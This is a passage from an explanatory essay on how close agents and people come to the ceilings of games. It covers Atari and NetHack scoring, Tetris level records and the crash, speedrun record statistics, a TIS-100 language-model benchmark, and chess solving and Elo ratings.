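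The human records vary in how demanding they are. Rainbow scored 127,029 in Star Gunner, well above the record of 77,400, which may be low because few people have competed seriously at the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57's 9,352 points are nearly twice the tester's score but less than 1% of the record of 1,219,200. The record in Pitfall! is 114,000, the highest possible score, which requires finding all 32 treasures without losing any points. Agent57 scored 18,756, which is 95,244 points below that maximum.

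### NetHack: most people lose

An Atari game is nearly the same every time, so a high score shows what the next player could achieve. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new dungeon for each game. To win, which players call ascending, the player has to descend through about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back up and offer it to a god. A character who dies stays dead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people take years to master the game without guides, and that it is hard to tell which earlier action led to a success or a death.

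In 2020, researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets programs play NetHack. The obvious measure was the game's own score. A player gets four points for each experience point, earned mostly by killing monsters, and about one point for each gold piece. Each new dungeon level adds 50 points, with an extra 1,000 for each level from 21 to 30.

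An agent that stays near the surface and kills weak monsters until it has 1,000 experience points adds 4,000 points to its score, while going down ten levels adds 500. This score therefore gives an agent trained to maximise it an incentive to stay near the surface, even though doing so may bring it no closer to the Amulet.

BALROG, a set of six games for testing language models, uses a different measure for NetHack. Its designers used records of human games to estimate how often players who had reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win, according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which adopts this as its main measure. An agent receives the higher of the two estimates for the levels it reached. The starting point counts as 0% and ascension as 100%.

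This measure has its own weaknesses. People who reach level 10 usually have decent armour and weapons by then, but an agent that runs straight down the stairs gets the same credit, even though it may be about to die. Also, most people who get through the first few levels still lose, so an agent could become much better at surviving the early game and gain only a point or two.

### Winning streaks

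On public NetHack servers, only about one game in a hundred ends in ascension, but the best players on the same servers have won more than 20 games in a row. This suggests that most games are winnable and that winning depends more on skill than on luck.

If a player wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of games before the first streak of n wins is (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ). For a streak of 20, this gives:

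| Chance of winning each game | Average number of games needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10⁴⁰ |
| 50% | about 2.1 million |
| 80% | about 430 |
| 90% | about 72 |

A player who won half their games of NetHack would need about two million games, on average, to win 20 in a row. Nobody plays that many, so a player with a streak of 20 almost certainly wins far more than half the time. If they have played several hundred games, a win rate of 80% is plausible. Such a player would win about 80 of 100 ordinary games if they took them over from the first move, instead of the one that the original players won. Roughly 79 of the 99 losses were therefore avoidable. The other 20 may have been due to bad luck, or to mistakes that an even better player would not make, so the environment ceiling is between 80% and 100%.

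The 1% figure includes beginners and games that people abandoned after a few minutes, so it understates what an ordinary player who tries to win can do. Players who want a long streak can also choose a strong starting character, and the best achievable win rate with a randomly chosen character may be lower. Neither point comes close to explaining the difference between 1% and 80%.

### Agents in the dungeon

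The NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, ranked its entries by the number of games they won and then by median in-game score. No entry won a game, so the score decided the ranking. Programs with handwritten rules of play did best, and the top three had a combined median score almost three times that of the top three neural networks. The neural networks had therefore not reached the limit of the game, even on a measure that rewards staying on the dungeon's upper levels.

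Language models did little better at first. When BALROG tested them in late 2024, the best model averaged less than 2% progress. Those results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, since agents have since gone from diamonds to the dragon in Minecraft. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which studies whether a different form of memory helps language models in long tasks, still uses NetHack as a test. It instructs its NetHack agent to gain experience and equipment and to descend only when prepared, which is closer to how strong players win than chasing points or diving for the stairs.

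### Is it fair to compare agents with the best?

Like a Minecraft speedrun, an Atari record is one person's best attempt out of many, whereas researchers usually report an agent's average. If the chance of dying stays constant throughout a game, so that scores follow an exponential distribution, a player who averages 10,000 points should expect a best score of about 75,000 in 1,000 games. Selection alone can therefore make a record seven or eight times the player's average. That could account for Agent57 scoring 22% of the record in Ms. Pac-Man, but not for a median of 3%, which would require a record about 33 times the average. Selection affects a streak less, because the player has to do well in every game.

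Record holders have also practised much longer than the tester's two hours, but on Atari the agents have had at least as much practice as the people. Ten thousand hours of Atari is about 2.2 billion frames, and Agent57 played more than 40 times that. LBC's billion frames come to about 4,600 hours, which a devoted player could match.

A player's practice and natural talent matter much less for judging whether an environment allows higher scores than for judging how efficiently an agent learns, because a score shows what is possible however much practice or talent it took.

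People also bring knowledge from outside the game. In the Atari game River Raid, they recognise a fuel container and fly over it to refuel. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that an agent trained only on the score learns to shoot the container for points and soon runs out of fuel. Experienced NetHack players know that writing the word "Elbereth" on the floor frightens most monsters, which few beginners would discover for themselves. *PRO-LONG*'s instructions happen to use that word as their example of how to type text.

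A win with a guide still proves that the dungeon was winnable, but it doesn't show whether losing agents lack knowledge or the ability to use it. To test this, an experimenter could give a losing agent a good strategy guide and let it play again. Language models have probably read such guides in training, so if the guide made no difference, the agent more likely lost because it executed its strategy poorly over thousands of moves.

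## Tetris, speedruns and TIS-100: what record tables show about remaining room

For years, the best players of Tetris on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) knew where each piece should go but could not move it there in time. The game came out in 1989 and has no ending. Pieces made of four blocks fall into a well, complete rows disappear, and the player loses when the pile reaches the top. The pieces fall faster as the player clears more rows, with the last increase at level 29. At the first Classic Tetris World Championship in 2010, people assumed that nobody could play past that level, according to Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)*. In 2024, a 16-year-old played through level 255.

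### Level 29

The NES draws about 60 frames a second. From level 29, a piece drops one row per frame instead of one every two, as janus notes in *Submission #10117*, the entry page for a tool-assisted run of the game. The well is 20 rows deep, so a piece reaches the floor in about a third of a second. Holding down a direction button shifts the piece sideways once every six frames, according to biggiemac42, a competitive player, in *Keeping Classic Tetris Interesting*. That allows three shifts in 20 frames, but reaching a wall can take five, because the well is ten columns wide and pieces appear near the middle. At the previous speed, the player had 40 frames, enough for six shifts.

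The limit therefore came from how fast a thumb could move a piece. Some players got around it by hypertapping, pressing the direction pad more than ten times a second instead of holding it down, as Tetris Interest's *The Rolling Revolution* explains. Twelve presses a second give four shifts in 20 frames. A newer technique, rolling, spread in 2021. The player drums several fingers on the back of the controller, pushing it into the other hand, and gets up to 20 presses a second, according to Digital Trends' *The NES version of Tetris has been beaten for the first time*. At that rate a piece can shift six times in 20 frames, so it can reach either wall even when the pile is a few rows high.

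Tom's Hardware dates the early steps, and the later ones come from the players' own accounts and press reports.

| Date | Player or program | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hypertapping | 30 |
| 2018 | Hypertapping | 31 |
| 2020 | Hypertapping | 35 |
| 2021 | StackRabbit, a program, on a modified version | 237 |
| December 2023 | Blue Scuti, rolling | 157, where the game crashed |
| October 2024 | dogplayingtetris, rolling, on a modified version | 255, then from 0 up to 91 |

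From 2011 to 2020 the human record rose by only five levels, but the program StackRabbit showed that the game had much more room. According to Nintendo Life (2022), its programmer, Greg Cannon, removed all limits on reaction time and button presses, though the program still had to react to random pieces as they appeared. Gizmodo reported that it scored 102,252,920 points in about an hour and five minutes, when the best human scores were just over 1.6 million. With faster reactions and button presses, a program could survive hundreds of levels at full speed, so the plateau came from the limits of human players.

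Once people could roll, tournament games risked becoming too long. From 2022 most organisers used a modified version that speeds up again at level 39, which restored the limit that rolling had removed from the original game.

### The counter and the crash

The score counter stops at 999,999, which players call a maxout. This caps the displayed score but doesn't affect how well anyone can play. To measure higher scores, players can use a version of the game with altered scoring code or work out the score from a video. When a player called Fractal161 set a record on the unaltered game on 20 December 2023, his screen showed 999,999, and other players calculated his score of 6,737,260 by going through every line he had cleared.

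The crash is a real fault in the program, and it involves the same counter. biggiemac42 (2023) explains it in *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*. One cleared line earns 40 points times the level plus one, which the program calculates by repeatedly adding 40 to the total. After each addition, it resets any total above 999,999 to that number. At level 155 it has to do this 156 times. The code that draws the screen can then start before the rest of the game logic has finished, and the game may freeze. Clearing one line to enter level 155 always causes a crash, while most later triggers only sometimes do.

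On 21 December 2023, Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old who plays as Blue Scuti, cleared three lines at once as he entered level 155 and so missed a trigger that was certain to crash the game. He crashed it two levels later by clearing a single line, after 1,511 lines and 6,850,560 points. By October 2024, eight people had crashed the original game. That many successes in under a year suggest that the technique mattered more than one player's exceptional talent.

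Many reports called this beating Tetris. biggiemac42, in *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash*, disagrees, because a careful player can avoid the crash and keep going. On level 156, each single line carries a crash risk of about 4%, so a player who clears all ten lines as singles has about a two in three chance of surviving. From level 247, just placing a piece can crash the game. On level 249, the player has to push down five of the seven shapes or switch off the next-piece preview as a piece lands, and a mistake crashes the game more than half the time.

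A player who completes level 255 returns to level 0, because the program stores the level in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. Players call this rebirth. Michael Artiaga (dogplayingtetris) was the first person to do it, on 5 October 2024. He played on Tetris Gym, a modified version that cannot crash, as biggiemac42 explains in *Celebrating New Achievements in NES Tetris*. DW wrongly reported that he skilfully avoided the glitches that break the game. At that time, nobody had done it on the original cartridge.

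So the two versions are environments with different ceilings. On the modified version, the pieces hardly limit the length of a game. Artiaga cleared a little over 4,000 lines, but the owner of the blog meatfighter.com wrote a program in 2014 that he expected to clear about 1.15 billion, with the crash disabled, before an impossible run of pieces ended its game.

His score can be compared with a computed ceiling. Clearing four lines at once, a move that is itself called a Tetris, earns 300 points per line times the level plus one, against 40 for a single. Artiaga's 3,300 lines up to the return match a game that starts on level 18, where the first 130 lines are on that level and each later level takes ten lines, except level 235, which takes 810 because of another bug. If every line belonged to a Tetris, the total would be

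300 × [130 × 19 + 10 × (20 + 21 + … + 256) + 800 × 236] ≈ 155 million.

Artiaga had 26.7 million points, or about 17% of that, when the game returned to level 0. He gave up most of the rest for safety, since a player at full speed often has to clear only one or two lines at a time to survive. Back at level 0, a Tetris earned 1,200 points again instead of 307,200, and 91 more levels added only about 2.8 million. More skill would still have raised his score there, but by very little.

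### Speedruns as data

Tetris is one game with an unusual history. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied how records behave more generally in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. A speedrun game can have several categories, each with its own agreed rules and record table. They took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 successive records by October 2022, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records.

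Let R_t be the t-th record time in a category. Their model is

ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) ≈ A × t^β,

with random scatter around the curve. For small improvements, the left side is almost the same as the percentage by which the new record beats the old one. A is the size of the first improvement, and β, which is negative, sets how quickly improvements shrink. With their average values for the first 50 records, A = 0.083 and β = −0.934, the first improvement is about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the forty-ninth about 0.2%.

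They gave each category its own A and β but assumed that all 25 pairs came from common distributions. The estimates for a category with few records therefore also draw on data from the other categories. To test the model, they fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed. The simplest forecast they compared it with was that the record would never change.

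| Forecast | Average absolute error | Error that weights large misses more |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.768% | 3.332% |
| Moving average of past improvements | 0.678% | 3.319% |
| Curve fitted to one category alone | 0.615% | 3.221% |
| Curve fitted to all categories together | 0.591% | 3.203% |

The shared curve cut the average error by 23%, even though it could use only the first ten records, while two of the three other methods could use every earlier record for each prediction. On the second measure, all four methods performed about equally, because most of the error came from a few very large improvements that none of them predicted. Erdil and Sevilla call some of these trend breaks, where a category improves slowly for a long time and then suddenly improves faster. Only a few of the 25 categories show a trend break, too few to test a model of when they happen.

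### A floor from ten records

A speedrun must have a floor, a shortest possible time, because no game takes zero seconds to finish. The model predicts a floor only if β is below −1. The improvements then shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the record levels off at R₁ × exp(A / (β + 1)). If β is −1 or higher, the improvements add up without limit and the predicted record falls towards zero.

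Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the speedruns twice, first to the first ten records in each category and then to the first 50. The early fit gives A = 0.131 and β = −1.297, which implies a floor, but the later fit does not imply one. The next table applies both curves to a category whose first record is 1,000 seconds, using the average coefficients and ignoring the scatter.

| Record number | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
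|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |
| 10 | 803 s | 813 s |
| 50 | 738 s | 689 s |
| 100 | 719 s | 638 s |
| 1,000 | 680 s | 482 s |
| Limit | 642 s | 0 s |

At the tenth record the two curves differ by about 1%, too little to tell them apart in a typical record table. But one never falls below 642 seconds, while the other passes that time at around the 95th record. Someone who trusted the early fit would have reported a limit on improvement that forty more records per category gave reason to doubt.

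More data didn't settle where the floor is. The 95% interval for the average β in the later fit runs from −1.011 to −0.858, which includes −1. Even at −1.011, the formula puts the floor at half a second, which is absurd for a game that people finish in ten minutes. The estimated spread between categories would put about a quarter of them below −1 and the rest above it, though every category has a floor in reality. The curve predicts the next few records well but is very poor at predicting the final one.

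Erdil and Sevilla conclude that the speedruns are "arguably close to saturation". Their data support only the weaker claim that new records now bring small improvements. Improvements of 0.2% at a time could mean that little room is left, or that players have exhausted one route and nobody has found the next.

### What they inferred about machine learning

They then applied the same method to machine-learning benchmarks, using results from Papers with Code up to November 2021. All the scores were error rates or could be converted to them. Since an error rate cannot fall below zero, they measured improvements in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. In their fit, the first improvement averaged 0.21, which is enough to reduce an error rate of 20% to about 17%.

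For each of 254 benchmarks, they held back the last improvement and predicted it from the earlier ones. Their predictions had an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement, on a measure that gives large misses more weight. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so they could not determine the shape of the curve from the data.

The average β was −0.57. Erdil and Sevilla reasoned that most benchmarks must have some error that no system can remove, such as error from wrong labels, and that improvements should shrink much faster as systems approach it. They saw no sign of this and inferred that the benchmarks were generally far from their ceilings.

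The inference is reasonable but rests on short histories. Each benchmark contributed fewer than four improvements to the fit on average. In the speedruns, β moved from −1.30 to −0.93 as the histories grew from ten records to 50, so an estimate from four or five results could easily shift too. The data also exclude benchmarks that hit a ceiling after one or two improvements, because they had too few records to qualify. This exclusion makes the remaining benchmarks look further from saturation. The −0.57 figure is an average over 254 benchmarks, some of which may have been near their ceilings.

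Their finding is compatible with the saturation that Akhtar and colleagues reported in many language-model benchmarks in 2026, because benchmarks with plenty of room in 2021 could have lost most of it since. The model also allows for sudden jumps, with about one improvement in 50 more than seven times as large as the trend predicts.

### Estimating an endpoint

Extreme-value statistics estimates a limit more directly, from how the best results thin out as they approach it. If runners' times bunch up just above 292 seconds, with none below, a limit is probably close, but if faster times get rarer and the gaps between them keep widening, there may be no limit nearby.

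In one common version, the analyst picks a cut-off, say 300 seconds, and keeps only the runs that beat it. Let y be the number of seconds by which a run beats the cut-off. For a wide range of distributions, if the cut-off is strict enough, the chance that such a run beats it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is in seconds, and the shape ξ determines how the tail ends. When ξ is negative, this chance reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so the estimated endpoint is the cut-off minus σ/|ξ|. When ξ is zero or positive, the tail has no endpoint.

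Suppose the fit gives σ = 2 and ξ = −0.25. The endpoint is then 300 − 2/0.25, or 292 seconds. With 100 runs below the cut-off, the standard error of ξ is about 0.075, so −0.1 is only two standard errors away. If σ stayed at 2, ξ = −0.1 would put the endpoint at 280 seconds. The best of the 100 runs would typically be around 294.5 seconds, so the remaining room could be about 2.5 seconds or about 14.5, and 100 runs are barely enough to distinguish the two.

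More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't fix a second problem. The method assumes that all the runs are independent draws from one distribution, which means the routes, techniques and kind of player stay the same throughout. Erdil and Sevilla show that speedrun records cannot have come about that way. If a record is in the top 10% of possible runs, breaking it takes ten attempts on average. The new record will be in the top 5% or so, and breaking that takes about 20. The gaps between records should therefore keep growing, by a factor of about 2.7 each time in the long run, but in the real tables they stay roughly constant or grow slowly.

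Their argument is clearest when applied to whole tables. In n independent attempts from a fixed distribution, the expected number of records is about ln(n) + 0.58, so a thousand attempts would give between seven and eight on average. Players would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to expect 50 records, which every category in their data has. They haven't made that many, so the distribution must have changed as players got better, more of them joined, and they found new routes.

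A newly found glitch is the clearest case of such a move. If somebody discovers a way through a wall that saves 30 seconds, the best players in the example will soon post times around 265 seconds, 27 below the estimated endpoint. The arithmetic was correct, but the 292 seconds estimated how fast people could finish by the old route, and the game's own limit was always lower. In Tetris, most methods would have put the endpoint in the high thirties or forties based on records of 30, 31 and 35, but rolling took players to 157 within three years. Endpoint estimates are safer when playing methods cannot change much, but a record table does not show whether they can.

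### Super Mario Bros. and tool-assisted runs

Tool-assisted speedruns avoid the limits of a player's speed and precision. The author works in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and produces a file listing the inputs that complete the game.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, another early NES game, a human player has come within about a third of a second, or 0.1%, of the best tool-assisted run. Niftski finished the game in about 4 minutes 54.6 seconds in September 2023, and the tool-assisted run, timed the same way, took about 4 minutes 54.3. In most levels the game checks only once every 21 frames whether to move on to the next, so a player who arrives a few frames earlier often saves no time. Further improvements come in steps of about a third of a second, except in the final level, where each frame saved shortens the run.

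A tool-assisted run proves that its own time is possible, so the shortest possible time is at most 4 minutes 54.3 seconds, and Niftski had at least a third of a second of headroom in the game itself. The gap puts no upper limit on the headroom, because a new glitch could allow a time faster than both runs, and would probably make the tool-assisted run faster too. Many people have searched *Super Mario Bros.* for a long time, so a large new saving is unlikely, but that judgement is based on the search rather than the gap.

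When fewer people compete for a goal, even tool-assisted times can be much slower than the best possible. janus submitted a tool-assisted run that crashes NES Tetris in 34 minutes 6 seconds to TASVideos, a site that collects such runs. The judge rejected it in January 2026 because an earlier attempt had taken 32 minutes 47 seconds, and the site had already rejected that one for poor optimisation. In the judge's view, neither run is close to optimal. Gibson took about 38 minutes to crash the game, according to 404 Media's *13-Year-Old Becomes First Person to Ever Beat Tetris*, but he was only trying to reach the crash, not to reach it quickly.

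The proof also depends on the emulator. quad8 produced a tool-assisted Tetris run that reached level 256 with the crash still enabled, avoiding it by pressing start and select at particular moments. biggiemac42 reports that the same inputs crashed the game at level 160 on a real console. The emulator had not reproduced the timing of the crash exactly. The run therefore shows that the crash can be avoided this way in that emulator, but leaves open whether it can be on the console the records are about.

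### TIS-100: language models against a ten-year table

In TIS-100, a puzzle game about programming an imaginary computer, manual dexterity doesn't matter. The computer has twelve nodes, each a tiny processor with two registers and room for 15 lines of code. Neighbouring nodes have to wait for each other to exchange a number, and even multiplication takes some planning. The game scores each working program on the cycles it takes to run, the nodes it uses and the instructions it contains. Lower is better for all three. Players have competed on a public table for about ten years.

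Because there are three scores, a puzzle may have no single best program. Suppose the table holds program A, with 100 cycles, 5 nodes and 30 instructions, and program B, with 120 cycles, 4 nodes and 25 instructions. A is faster and B is smaller. A new program C, with 110 cycles, 5 nodes and 28 instructions, sets no record, but it is faster than B and has fewer instructions than A, so it is a new compromise between them. A program with 125 cycles, 5 nodes and 30 instructions adds nothing, because both A and B are at least as good on every score. The Pareto frontier is the set of programs that no other program matches or beats on all three scores.

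In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models received the game and its manual but not the table of players' records. They attempted the game's 47 puzzles and eight more from community tournaments. Each model had one scored attempt per puzzle, with 10 minutes for an easy puzzle, 30 for a medium one and 45 for a hard one, or about 26 hours in total. Models were told to keep improving each program after it worked. Wincon froze the players' table on 15 October 2026 and counted a model's program as a new frontier point only if no program in the table tied or beat it on all three scores. The program also had to run again in a fresh copy of the game and pass 100,000 tests, which guards against solutions that work only on the examples shown.

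The models found 133 new frontier points on 18 of the 55 puzzles. Three of them took fewer cycles than any program in the table.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Puzzles with new points | Closeness to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 55 | 11 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 11 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 8 | 76.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 7 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54 | 6 | 75.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 52 | 5 | 70.2 |
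| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53 | 1 | 66.0 |

In the last column, 100 means matching the players' records. The best models fell well short of those records on average, though they beat some of them. Solving puzzles was also a different skill from improving on the records. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved one more puzzle than Fable 5.1, but it found new points on only one puzzle, while Fable 5.1 found them on five. Five of the 16 models found none. If the benchmark had counted only solved puzzles, the top two models would have tied at the maximum.

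The models were not given the table, but it had been public for years, and their training data may have included many players' programs and discussions of tricks. This makes it harder to judge how inventive the models were. It matters less for whether there was room left for improvement, since a program that beats every entry in the table cannot be a copy of one.

But the 133 points overstate how wrong the table was, because players had put most of their effort where there was something to win. biggiemac42, in *Tracking the global Opus Magnum records*, recalls that an earlier TIS-100 table had four categories for each puzzle, so an in-between program like C would have earned its author nothing. Some of the new points probably fill gaps of that kind, which players could have filled long ago if they had wanted to. The three cycle records are harder to explain this way, because speed was one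 of the game's own scores and the best entries could still be improved after people had competed on it for a decade.

Before October 2026, the table had looked settled on these puzzles. The models then improved on its records in under an hour per puzzle, and within days players had improved most of the models' programs. So the models had not reached the true frontier either, and the best entries at each stage reflected what the latest solver had thought of.

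However, the players got new programs to study just as they got a reason to return to puzzles that some of them may have left alone for years. If the models' programs contained unfamiliar ideas, the players may have needed them to improve the records. But bringing people back through publicity may have been enough, in which case a tournament with prizes might have produced similar gains without any models. Wincon's result shows that the records had room for improvement, but not which of these explains why nobody had improved them earlier.

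On the other 37 puzzles, no model found a new point. Some of those frontiers may be complete, particularly on easy puzzles where the programs are only a few lines long. But each model made only one attempt of at most 45 minutes, which is a light search, and the 16 models are far from independent. In some cases, it is possible to prove that a record can't be improved. If a puzzle feeds in 40 numbers through one port and a node can read at most one per cycle, no program can finish in fewer than 40 cycles, so nobody could improve on the cycle count of an entry with exactly 40. For a very short program, a computer could also try every shorter one to confirm that none works.

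## Chess and Go: near-perfect play and the distance people had left

Checkers has a proven ceiling. The game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so nobody can score more than half a point against a perfect opponent. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced the proof in *Checkers Is Solved*, at the end of a project that began in 1989.

### Solved games

Solving a game means finding its result under perfect play. An ultra-weak solution gives only that result. For example, the first player wins at Hex, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures the result from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise.

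Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and is weakly solved, meaning that the result of perfect play is known from the opening but not from every position. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game, computing the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, using the earlier results at each step. This gave them exact results for 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until every line they needed ended in a known result. They could skip most positions because proving that White can hold a draw requires only one good White reply to each Black move. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in five million.

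A player can score at most half a point per game against a perfect opponent, but a strong player can score much more against people, who make mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. He could hardly have lost less often, but a better player might have won some of the games he drew.

Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and nobody has solved it, though most experts expect a draw. Exact results exist only for positions with few pieces, in collections called tablebases. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free set that covers every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *Op1* (February 2026) describes a partial eight-piece set that takes up 63 TiB. This set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other, according to Ajedrecista's *Tablebase suggestion* (2026).

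Tablebases also show how well chess programs, known as engines, play these endings. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the developers of a leading engine, compares versions with and without tablebases for positions of up to six pieces. The tablebases added 16.5 points to the rating of Stockfish 9, but only 2.7 to that of Stockfish 15. The smaller gain is good evidence that the later version gets near-perfect results in simple endings without them, but it doesn't show how well Stockfish plays with 25 pieces on the board.

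### Why clear differences give small rating gaps

Those points are Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts an average score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%.

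Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match in which one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. If the two engines were equally strong, that engine would win at least 19 of the 21 decisive games only about once in 9,000 matches, so it is clearly better. But its score of 58.5 points out of 100 corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo (400 × log₁₀(0.585/0.415)). Without the draws, its wins and losses would give a lead of about 390.

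Draws also limit how large the gap can be. If a fraction D of the games are draws, even a player who wins all the others scores only 1 − D/2 per game, so the gap cannot exceed 400 × log₁₀((2 − D)/D). At a draw rate of 79%, that is 74 points. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds* (2026) gives a fitted draw rate of 98.7% for a September 2026 version of Stockfish playing itself from positions it judges even. At that rate, the largest possible gap is about 4.5 points.

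This flat payoff doesn't mean that Stockfish is within five points of perfect play. Two copies of the same engine may draw because both miss the same winning chances, some of which a perfect player would take. An anonymous forum post, *the rating of a perfect player*, points out that humans rated around 2700 also often draw with one another, yet top engines beat them almost every time. Engines also still make mistakes. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated a position as almost certainly won for White, while the rival engine Leela had found a defence.

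### Starting from unbalanced openings

Testers can make the difference between engines show up in the results again by starting games from positions where White already has a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours after the first game. The better engine is more likely to win as White and draw as Black, which gives it 1½ points out of 2.

In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl collected such positions from human games and tested them on Stockfish 16 and another strong engine, Torch 1. The next table shows Stockfish's results in sets of 1,000 games.

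| White's advantage after the opening, in pawns | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 347 | 537 | 116 | 82 |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 415 | 426 | 159 | 92 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 |

With the same engines and time per move, the gap between the engines was more than five times as large when the openings gave White a modest advantage as when they were balanced. If we treat the games as independent, we would need about five times as many games from balanced openings to separate the engines with the same certainty.

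If White's advantage is too large, White wins whichever engine plays it, and the pair ends 1–1. That probably explains part of the fall to 67 points in the last row, though some of it may be noise. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion among Stockfish's developers, reports a match between two copies of the engine in which the copy that could search twice as many positions still lost a game in about a quarter of the openings. Kappe, in *UHO Draw Death?*, warns that more pairs may end 1–1 as engines improve, so the unbalanced test could eventually reach a ceiling too.

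Stockfish hasn't reached a plateau yet. The announcements for Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 report gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 Elo points over the previous version. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18.

### Games at odds

Testers measure the distance between engines and people by taking pieces away from the engine. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, and special versions start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* on matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* includes a result against Fabiano Caruana, who is also one of the best. The later results come from Leela Chess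 Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Opponent | Leela plays without | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9½–4½ |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |
| Caruana | Knight | Blitz | Won 8½–½ |
| Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Rook | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
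| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Tournament players, average rating 2166 | Rook | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 blitz games in all, with about three minutes per player plus a second or two per move. Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first titled player to finish ahead at queen-for-knight odds. Apart from him, only the international master Felix Xie came close to an even score, losing 25–32.

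In a level game, a draw against an engine could mean that the person played perfectly. But a person who starts with an extra rook should win every time with perfect play, so the highest achievable score is almost certainly 100%. The tournament players scored 29% of the points, 71 percentage points below that. In every game they won, their accuracy was at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's.

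Short thinking time explains much of the grandmasters' losses in blitz. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, where the people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela itself played at blitz speed in both. In the same forum thread, Blass quotes Kaufman as saying that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led a classical match at knight odds 4–3 with one game to play in January 2025. After the Jerusalem tournament, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a fair classical opponent would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds.

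These results also depend on Leela playing for human mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is safe but wins nothing extra from a predictable opponent. When Leela starts without a queen, every move probably loses against perfect replies, so a perfect analysis would rate them all equally bad. Leela's odds versions tend to choose moves that make the position hard for people, for instance by keeping it closed. The best possible score against people may therefore be higher than perfect play alone would achieve.

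### Game depth and the perfect player

Game depth is the number of skill steps between random and perfect play. Suppose a player at each step scores 75% against players one step below. Each step is then 191 Elo points. If random play had a rating of 0 and perfect play 3600, chess would have about 19 steps.

The count depends on the size of the step. A step of 100 points, which corresponds to a 64% score, would give 36. The count also depends on the rating of random play, which is hard to establish because random players lose virtually every game to people. Draws limit the count at the top. A player must draw no more than half the games to score 75%, so once the best players draw nearly every game from a level position, none of them can score a full step above the others, even if one is much better at defending bad positions.

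Published estimates of a perfect player's rating differ by several hundred points.

| Estimate | Method |
|---|---|
| 3500–3600 | Extending a line from human players' error rates to zero errors |
| 3700–3800 | Extending one engine's shrinking gains from extra time to zero |
| About 4000 | Judgement about where an unbeatable machine would sit on the human scale |

The first comes from the computer scientist Ken Regan, who defended it in *Truth From Zero* (2017) while noting that many others considered it low. One version of his model sets a player's rating at 3,571 − 15,413e, where e is the average error per move in adjusted pawn units, so a player who makes no errors is rated 3,571. But the formula is based on players rated between 2200 and 2700, so 3,571 is almost 900 points beyond the data. The model also counts only errors that Rybka 3, an engine much weaker than today's, could detect,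 so a player with no measured errors might still not play perfectly.

The second estimate, from 2016, appears in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* and concerns Komodo, another engine, playing against itself. Extra time may stop helping Komodo because its evaluation of positions is limited or because of draws, and either could happen before its play is perfect. The third is a rough figure from Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, in ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*

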